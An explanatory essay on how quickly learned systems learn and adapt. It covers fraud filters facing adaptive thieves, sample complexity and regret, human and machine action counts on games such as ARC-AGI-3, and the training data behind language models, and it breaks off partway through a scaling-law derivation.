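# How quickly learned systems learn and adapt when an adversary changes tactics

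## What is being measured

A learned system is a program produced by machine learning, so its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is *sample-efficient* if it needs little data or interaction to reach a stated level of performance, and it *adapts quickly* if it needs little new experience once conditions change. An example of a learned system is the filter that a bank or web shop uses to block fraudulent card payments. Thieves it blocks have a reason to change tactics.

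*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes how a fraud filter works from inside the travel site Booking.com. For each payment, the filter receives *features*, which are facts about the purchase and the buyer's behaviour. Its output helps decide whether the shop approves the payment, asks for more verification, blocks it or passes it to a human investigator. The filter was trained on past payments with *labels*, which record whether each payment turned out to be fraudulent. A thief whose attempt fails is likely to modify the attack until one succeeds, and from then on the old payments are a poor guide to the new ones. Such a change in the incoming data is called *drift*. Tax and colleagues distinguish adversarial drift, which comes from attackers trying to beat the filter, from natural drift, which would have happened whatever filter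 the shop ran, such as changes due to Christmas shopping or the COVID-19 pandemic. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because an event such as a redesign of the payment page can make thousands of honest customers look unusual overnight.

British card fraud has shifted towards smaller and more frequent thefts. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Compared with 2018, the peak year for losses, thieves in 2025 took 11 per cent less money in 44 per cent more cases. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with lowering the average, although thieves now get round them by talking customers into revealing the codes. Which?, the consumer organisation, suggests that thieves may prefer small payments because banks are less likely to notice them. The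 annual totals are consistent with both explanations, but they are too coarse to show how quickly any particular fraud filter adapted.

### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

The payment filter is a product of *supervised learning*. The learner receives examples labelled with the right answer and looks for a function that also gives the right answer on other cases. Often that function is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, explains that the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, so a table of stored answers is not enough and the weights have to generalise to cases outside the training data.

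In *reinforcement learning*, an *agent* learns by acting in an *environment*, without being given the right answers. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns the next observation and a *reward*, a number that may be positive or negative. One *interaction* is an action together with the observation and reward that follow it. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, written π, which may prescribe a single action for each situation or give each action a probability.

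Interactions come in *episodes*. A game of chess is one episode, and the only reward that differs from zero may arrive with the last move, which leaves the agent to work out which of forty earlier moves deserved the credit. If an episode has H steps and the reward at step h is r_h, the value of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

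The agent searches for a high-value policy by trying actions and adjusting. Plaat notes that each trial may be costly. A robot wears out its joints, and a shop that experiments with its approvals loses money.

A fraud filter falls between the two settings. The shop eventually learns whether a payment was honest if it approves the payment, but not if it blocks it. The filter's actions therefore partly determine which data the next version will train on, as an agent's do. Tax and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to approve a fixed percentage of payments regardless of the filter's output and accept the fraud among them in order to get unbiased labels.

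### Where the change is stored

If the thieves switch methods, the shop can respond with a *weight update*, in which engineers train the network further on recent cases. This changes the network's stored parameters, and the change lasts after the task ends. Another option is *in-context adaptation*, in which the weights stay the same and the behaviour changes because of what the system has received during the current task. For example, a language model that reads last week's confirmed frauds alongside today's payment may classify that payment differently, but it returns to its old behaviour when the list of frauds is removed.

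*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same thing in agents that learn from rewards. A pretrained agent solves a new task by conditioning on its own history of observations and actions, and its performance improves as that history grows. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) draws the boundary by how the agent adapts. The history may be text or the internal memory of a recurrent network (one that carries a running state from step to step), as long as no training step changes the weights.

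Some of the adaptation can also happen outside the network. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) lists a retained external artifact as another place for adaptation, alongside context and parameters. Fraud departments have used such artifacts for years. Tax and colleagues report that an investigator who spots a new attack can write a rule by hand, which covers the gap until the model learns the pattern. These routes can work together, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies context and weight updates side by side in agents already in use. A *fixed system* is a deployed system whose weights do not change between uses, though its behaviour within a task may still change a great deal.

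### Three budgets

"It learns fast" can mean that a system needed little training data, that it needs few interactions or examples to learn a new task, or that a corrected version is in use soon. People often confuse these, but a system can do well on one and badly on another.

An invented example shows the difference. Thieves find a new way past the fraud filters of two shops, and each shop then suffers 500 fraudulent payments a day until it corrects its filter. Filter A trained on 50 million past payments and needs only 40 labelled cases of the new fraud to recognise it. But its labels come from card issuers' notices, which take 21 days to arrive, and the shop takes another 7 days to approve any change. Filter B trained on 200,000 payments and needs 2,000 labelled cases. Its investigators label every case the day it happens, and the shop retrains the filter overnight, so the corrected filter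 is running after 4 days.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments used in training | 50,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Labelled cases of the new fraud needed | 40 | 2,000 |
| Days until the corrected filter is in use | 28 | 4 |
| Fraudulent payments let through meanwhile | 14,000 | 2,000 |

Filter A needs a fiftieth as many new examples as the other filter but lets through seven times as much fraud. If the thieves work around the clock, its 40 cases occurred within the first two hours, but it didn't yet have the labels. The invented delays are close to real ones. Tax and colleagues say that an investigator's verdict takes minutes to days, that an outside notice takes days to weeks, and that e-commerce firms have the computing power to retrain daily. A better learning algorithm might therefore save such firms very little time.

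The distinction between the first two budgets matters just as much when comparing machines with people. By late 2026 the best models needed about as many actions as people did in one bounded test of unfamiliar games, but they had been trained on far more data than any person encounters growing up. Whether they are efficient learners therefore depends on which budget is measured.

### Sample complexity

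Learning theory has a precise version of "how many examples are enough". Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, states it for the classic criterion of *probably approximately correct* learning. Fix a tolerable error rate ε and a tolerable chance of failure δ. After m labelled examples the learner returns a rule ĥ, whose error rate er(ĥ) is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh case. The *sample complexity* M(ε, δ) is the smallest m for which some learning algorithm guarantees

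$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{er}(\hat h) \le \varepsilon\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

whichever rule in a given set is the true one, and whatever the distribution of cases. It is a worst-case number. A learner on a friendly problem may need far fewer.

For a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, there is a simple upper bound, which *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) gives as

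$$M(\varepsilon,\delta) \le \left\lceil \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

A bad rule, one with an error rate above ε, agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The set H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

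With a million candidate rules, a tolerable error rate of 1 per cent and a failure chance of 5 per cent, the bound is ln(1,000,000/0.05)/0.01 = 16.81/0.01, or 1,682 examples after rounding up. Halving the tolerable error rate doubles the bound. Cutting the candidates from a million to a thousand lowers it only to 991, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. One way *prior knowledge*, everything a learner brings to a task before its first interaction, can reduce the number of examples needed is by ruling out candidates in advance.

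If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a fraud filter that approves everything has an error rate of 0.1 per cent and passes the 1 per cent test without having learned anything, so the stated level of performance needs to be chosen carefully. A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes the training examples are independent and come from the same source as the later test cases. A thief who changes method breaks that assumption, and training on the 1,682 examples then guarantees nothing about the filter's accuracy on next week's payments.

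### Regret

Sample complexity counts the examples needed to reach a standard and ignores the mistakes made on the way. *Regret* charges for those mistakes. It is the reward that a learner loses, over its whole run, compared with a stated benchmark strategy, and the usual benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight. Let π_k be the learner's policy in episode k and g_k the opponent's policy, or more generally the conditions, in that episode. In the form that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, use for two-player games, the regret after K episodes is

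$$\mathrm{Regret}_K = \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\pi,\,g_k} - V^{\pi_k,\,g_k}\right)$$

In this example, each day is an episode and the reward is the money saved from thieves. Over 100 days, the best single check would have saved £1,000 a day. The learner saves £600 a day for 20 days while it experiments, then settles on the best check. Its regret is 100 × 1,000 − (20 × 600 + 80 × 1,000) = £8,000, or £80 a day. If the learner keeps using the best check, its average daily regret shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Theorists usually ask for this kind of regret, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

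### Stationary environments and two kinds of adversary

An environment is *stationary* if its rules stay the same over time, even if it includes chance or an opponent. Liu and colleagues point out that a learner whose opponent follows a fixed policy faces a stationary environment, because the opponent's moves are then another source of chance with a constant pattern. For example, a filter faces a stationary environment when a gang repeats the same trick at random hours.

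Once the rules or the opponents change, the environment is *non-stationary*, and it then matters what drives the change. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give the formal distinction. They let the adversary choose a loss function f_t for each round t, which in principle may depend on everything the learner has done so far, x_1 to x_t. An *oblivious adversary* must choose functions that ignore the past:

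$$f_t(x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1},x_t) = f_t(x'_1,\ldots,x'_{t-1},x_t)$$

for any two histories. Oblivious does not mean harmless. Such an adversary may be malicious and have unlimited computing power; it merely cannot react. An *adaptive adversary* is free of that restriction and can change tactics in response to what the learner does. Between the two lie adversaries with limited memory. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) the adversary's policy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, so a learner that holds one policy for m episodes will meet a settled response.

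Card thieves adapt. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) says that they test the detection system constantly. Tax and colleagues add that thieves sometimes retry old attacks to check whether the filter still catches them, which suggests a fairly long memory. Thieves are also weaker than the adversary assumed in the theory, because they control the features only indirectly, through what the shop's website allows a customer to do. Tax and colleagues admit that how thieves choose their next move is poorly understood.

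The ordinary definition of regret is misleading against an adaptive adversary, because its benchmark policy faces the same g_k that the learner faced, as though the opponent would have behaved identically whatever the learner had done. Arora and colleagues construct an adversary that shows the problem, and their example can be adapted to a shop that can run check A or check B. If thieves meet check A on the first day, they discover a flaw that defeats both checks and take £1,000 on every later day. If they meet check B, they give up. The shop starts with A and loses £99,000 over 100 days. It would have lost nothing by running B from the start, but its regret is zero, because on each of those days the other check would have lost just as much, given what the thieves already knew.

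*Policy regret* corrects this by comparing the learner's reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned against the responses it would have provoked. In the example, policy regret is the full £99,000. The two definitions give the same number when the adversary is oblivious.

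## How many actions people and machines need in an unfamiliar game

Video games make it easy to compare how quickly people and machines learn, because both can start without knowing the rules and a researcher can count every interaction. The environment is usually stationary, so the player doesn't have to keep up with a changing opponent. In 2021, standard learning algorithms were often more than a thousand times less efficient than people at such games. By September 2026, a commercial model was finishing unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person who finished them.

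### Ninety games in 2021

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) recorded 300 people playing 90 Atari-style games. Some games require quick reactions. In many others, players must find a long sequence of steps and earn nothing until they complete it. People usually learned a game in a few minutes and completed it within 1,000 actions.

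The team ran two *deep reinforcement learning* agents, whose decisions come from a neural network, on the same games. Double DQN (DDQN) trains its network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, and Rainbow combines that method with several later improvements. The team also built EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which starts with some of the knowledge a human player has.

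They scored each player by its learning efficiency, κ, which depends on how much of the game the player finished and how fast. For a player who completes w of a game's n levels in t steps, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{w}{n} \times \frac{w}{t}$$

In the game *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. Efficiency is the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step, so a player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and did not win the other three within a million. Even if only the first 250,000 steps count, its efficiency is 2/5 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower than that player's.

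EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it outperformed people on about two-thirds of them. A factor of ten is a generous standard, since an agent that took 4,000 actions where a person took 500 would meet it. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. Both algorithms begin by acting at random, and Tsividis and colleagues point out that they are still doing so after 1,000 actions, when most people have finished.

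What DDQN learned also transferred poorly to new layouts. In *Butterflies*, the player must catch butterflies before they touch every cocoon on the screen. DDQN solved four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, then failed the fifth for the rest of its million steps because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently. People and EMPA had no trouble with the new layout.

### How EMPA works out the rules

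EMPA builds a *world model*, a description of how the environment responds to actions, and uses it to plan. It writes this description in the Video Game Description Language, a small programming language for games of this kind. The description lists the classes of object, how each one moves, what happens when objects of two classes touch (one may push, destroy or pick up the other), and what ends the game in a win or a loss. EMPA can run the description like a game engine to predict what an action would do.

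With ten classes of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA ranks the candidates by Bayes' rule. If θ is a candidate description, s the game states so far and a the actions taken, then

$$P(\theta \mid s, a) = \frac{P(s \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(s \mid \theta', a)\,P(\theta')}$$

P(θ) is the prior, or how plausible the description was before play began, and P(s | θ, a) is the probability of seeing those states if the description were true. The denominator sums this product over all the candidates, so it does not affect their ranking.

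A few observations may be enough to tell how a creature in a game behaves. In an invented example, a creature either chases the player or wanders, and the two are equally likely at first. A chaser always steps towards the player, while a wanderer picks one of four directions at random. A chaser would step towards the player three times in a row with probability 1, and a wanderer with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64. After three such steps, the probability that the creature is a chaser is 64/65, or about 98 per cent.

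The number of examples needed to identify a game can be manageable even with 3.6 × 10³⁷ candidates. In the bound on sample complexity given earlier, it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the natural logarithm of 3.6 × 10³⁷ is only about 86. That bound assumes random examples, and EMPA can learn from fewer because it chooses what to observe. It plans routes whose only purpose is to make two classes of object touch for the first time, since untried contacts are the most informative events in these games.

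EMPA plans by simulating sequences of actions under the most probable description of the game, following the most promising ones first. It assigns credit for reaching subgoals, such as picking up a key, and for moving closer to them, which guides the search long before the game gives any reward. It discards simulated states that are too similar to earlier ones, and it looks fewer steps ahead when the game is changing fast. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced the planned exploration with a method that relies on random actions, EMPA failed badly in games that need a long series of steps before the first reward. Removing any one of the planning aids left it unable to solve even one level of some games.

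Much of EMPA's speed comes from knowledge its designers built in. The study drew its inspiration and some of its games from a competition whose games are all written in the Video Game Description Language, so EMPA was searching among the right kind of answers from the start. It also received a list of the objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to recognise them on a screen. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that DDQN and Rainbow are not designed to use human background knowledge, and say they ran them only to measure how much such knowledge could help. They report a potential thousandfold gain in efficiency, at least for games of this type.

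### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games built by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), tests whether a general-purpose system can learn this quickly without a purpose-built language, which the 2021 study did not test. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and rely on basic ideas such as that objects persist, collide and fall. Each game has at least six levels, beginning with an easy introduction, and the later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

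Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, without having seen it before, and a limit of 30 minutes. The designers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, and revised or dropped the others. Testers were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The ARC Prize Foundation has published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

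For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The human baseline h is the median of these numbers, or the higher of the middle two if an even number of people finished. If the machine completes the level in a actions, its score according to the printed formula is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. The official test stops a machine at five times the human median, so a run that needed 100 actions would end at 50 with no score for the level. Without that limit, it would score 1 per cent.

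Later levels count for more. If the machine completes the first k of a game's n levels, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

In a six-level game, the last level carries 6/21 (29 per cent) of the weight and the first only 5 per cent. The left-hand term prevents a machine from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The total score is the average over all games.

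The formula for a level's score and the text around it give different maximums for a machine that beats the human baseline. The text gives 115 per cent, but the formula applies the cap before squaring, which allows 1.15², or 132 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also caps the score at 115 per cent, and Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) writes the formula with the cap outside the square.

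A machine can score 100 per cent for a game without matching the human baseline on every level, because a surplus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another. If it earns the maximum on the first five of six levels, the 115 per cent cap lets it use 26 per cent more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100 per cent. Under the printed formula, it can use about 2.3 times the baseline number. ARC Prize claims that a score of 100 per cent means at least human efficiency on every level of every game, which is too strong under either version.

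### From 0.5 per cent to 99.9 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the commercial models, with 0.50 per cent on the semi-private games. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both companies' next models scored lower than Opus 4.6, with 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, and uses 160 replays to explain why.

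The models often identified what a key did but failed to build on it. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 identified the key that turned the container by its fourth action and the key that applied the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two. It cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions with a mistaken theory of what a click did, then got stuck on the second, which required the correct rule. GPT-5.5 played one puzzle as if it were the arcade game *Breakout*.

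Scores rose over the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in two *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and may use. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record of a long game so that earlier work remained available.

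ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

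The harness made more difference than the effort setting. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July, when retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, which means that the test has no room left to show improvement. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. As TNW points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, however, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

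These percentages combine levels that a machine never finished with levels that it finished inefficiently, so they don't show how many actions it took. ARC Prize therefore compared the action counts directly. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that machines able to solve the games might still need many more exploratory actions than people.

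Astra adapted in context by building explicit world models. EMPA had also built such models, but in a language that its designers supplied. Astra made up a compact shorthand during the game and used it to note where objects were, what each control did and which moves came next. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

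### Results since September

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), it was the first model to reach 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it did so with a provider adapter, so its score is 0.1 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's best result.

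According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had already cleared every level in a harness from Nvidia. But Banwait lists Nvidia's perfect score as self-reported and achieved on the public games. ARC Prize does not accept results on those games as evidence of progress, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human solutions.

Much smaller systems have also improved. Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition run openly available models on a single graphics processor, without internet access, for at most nine hours. Banwait's entry scored 16.53 on the hidden games, while the winner of the first interim prize scored 1.21. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56 per cent. That score does not mean that Tufa Labs' system is a better general learner than Astra was in the Standard harness, because competitors can tailor their software to this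 kind of game, and ARC Prize tries to exclude such tailoring from its official leaderboard.

### How fair the comparison is

The "median human" baseline is stricter than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In one game all ten testers finished, but in another only 2 of 14 did. The baselines for the later levels, which carry the most weight, therefore come from players good enough to get that far.

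OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but its estimate is plausible because fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The private games are harder than the public ones, so Astra's 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness was probably also above the average tester's level.

The choice of games also favoured people. ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games on 486 testers and kept only games that at least two people had solved. It did not require that a machine be able to solve them.

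Only moves that reach the game count, so a model can reason for as long as its budget allows before making one. Banwait notes that this favours heavy computation over trial and error. The human testers had limited time, and their $5 bonus depended on finishing the game rather than on using few actions, so they lost little by pressing a key just to see what happened. Part of Astra's lead may therefore reflect a more cautious style of play rather than a better ability to learn from each interaction. Astra's run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting only actions makes sense if the aim is to measure how much experience a learner needs, but not if the learner has to respond within seconds.

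Another difference is that people saw a picture of the game, while models got each frame as text. Banwait tested how much this matters by giving Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. With a raw grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions. When it also had a description of the scene and could write code, it needed 6. The human baseline was about 10.

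Banwait concludes that perception rather than planning is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. His diagnostic had only one trial per format, which is weak support for that conclusion, although his other tests also favour structured descriptions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that the text format does not hold models back. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when it used a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model transform its observations with code, so the raw format could still be a problem. If the text format does hold models back, Astra's low action counts are more impressive.

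Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but its developer could still have trained it on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier collections of static puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' numerical colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games different from the public ones. That makes practice on the public games less useful, but counting actions from the first move still leaves out the data used to train the model.

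ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and it describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a single observation can be enough to learn a rule. Players can also restart a level after a mistake. Some games contain enemies, such as the patrols in the maze, but enemies that follow fixed rules are part of a stationary environment. An opponent that also learns could change tactics as soon as the player had worked them out. The action counts from these games do not measure how quickly a person or a model would recover from such a change.

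## Prior knowledge and the data behind it

Prior knowledge can replace a great deal of experience. In a guessing game with 1,024 possible rules, where each yes-or-no answer eliminates half of those that remain, a player needs ten answers to find the right rule, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but only three if the player already knows that the rule is one of eight.

If the assumption is wrong, that learner can never find the rule, because it considers only those eight. A safer learner treats the eight as favourites and first asks whether the rule is among them. If it is, three more answers identify it, for a total of four. If it isn't, 1,016 rules remain and the total is eleven. A learner without favourites would need ten answers in either case, so having them saves six when the guess is right and adds one when it is wrong.

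### What people bring to a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game and then disguised parts of it to find out which assumptions help people most. The player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Each version had the same layout and shortest solution, and was played by a new group of 120 people who were not told how the game worked.

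| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
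| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning gravity sideways or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes.

Players use pictures to work out what the goal is as well as what to avoid. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 did. More general assumptions mattered even more. When decoys were added to the plain blocks, players could no longer assume that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and they took another 3.4 minutes. When every platform and ladder looked different, players could no longer assume that similar things behave alike, which added 2.9 minutes to the version with textured space. With all the visual cues hidden, people explored almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute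 average covers only those who finished, it may understate how long a typical player would need.

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People finished that game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 with disguised graphics. The agent, which had a built-in reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million either way. Other versions hid what objects were, added decoys or textured the empty space, and none of these changes made a significant difference to the agent. But removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The agent used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the screen, so its designers had unintentionally given it the human assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

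Disguising the graphics cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600, so knowledge of what things look like explains only part of the gap in the small game. But the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The experiment can't show how much of their remaining advantage came from this knowledge and how much, if any, came from the way people learn.

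Strong assumptions can also stop people from exploring. In a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### When practice cannot reveal the right rule

Prior knowledge also helps a learner choose between rules that fit its experience equally well. In the Atari game *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball, which a person would be unlikely to think of doing. Both rules work, and more practice against the same opponent won't reveal which one the agent has learned.

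Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, exposed such shortcuts by making games easier. They overwrote parts of the games' memory so that, for example, the opponent in *Pong* stands still after hitting the ball, or the traffic stops in a road-crossing game. The agents had trained on 200 million frames (50 million actions) of the original games, and their weights stayed fixed while they played the altered versions.

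About 130 people also took part, each playing one game. They practised the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in *Bank Heist* and noticeably lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from the screen image, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

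These results exaggerate the typical difference between people and agents. The researchers picked the 15 games because most agents did worse on the altered versions and they expected people to do as well or better. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights could not change. But in a broader test on 17 games, every type of agent still did worse on the altered versions. The agents whose performance fell least, by about 20 per cent overall, used decision trees and received a list of the objects on the screen. IMPALA still performed above the level of human experts on average in the altered games, so it played well but adapted poorly.

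### How much text a language model reads

The large models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 start with much broader prior knowledge than these agents. Most of it comes from *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this with human experience in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million by adulthood, whereas the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a gap Patel calls "close to a million fold difference".

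Patel's figure for people follows from his assumptions, since 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day over 18 years comes to 210 million words. The ratio of a million is too high for most of his range, because it would take 200 trillion tokens. Dividing 10 trillion tokens by 200 million gives 50,000, and 100 trillion gives 500,000. The LessWrong essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists published totals for open models from 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, which is 74,000 to 200,000 times Patel's human total.

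Patel may also overestimate how much language people encounter. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Entrants in the competition had to train language models on at most 100 million words, though a model could read the same words repeatedly. On its tests, the best entries beat Llama 2, which had been trained on trillions of words.

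Those tests are narrow. Many check whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Llama 2's lower scores therefore suggest that a model can learn grammar from about as much text as a child hears, but they are little evidence of how much text it needs to learn medicine or programming. A leading model is trained on text about far more subjects than any person studies, and part of Patel's ratio reflects this breadth rather than slow learning.

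### Whether a larger model would close the gap

Larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy, and the brain has more synapses than any current model has weights. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law to test whether size could explain the gap. Researchers at DeepMind published this formula in 2022 after fitting it to many training runs. It predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

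$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are fitted constants, with a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Suppose a developer has chosen N and D to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing. Computing is roughly proportional to N × D, so at the best choice a slightly larger model with slightly less data must give the same loss. This requires

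$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

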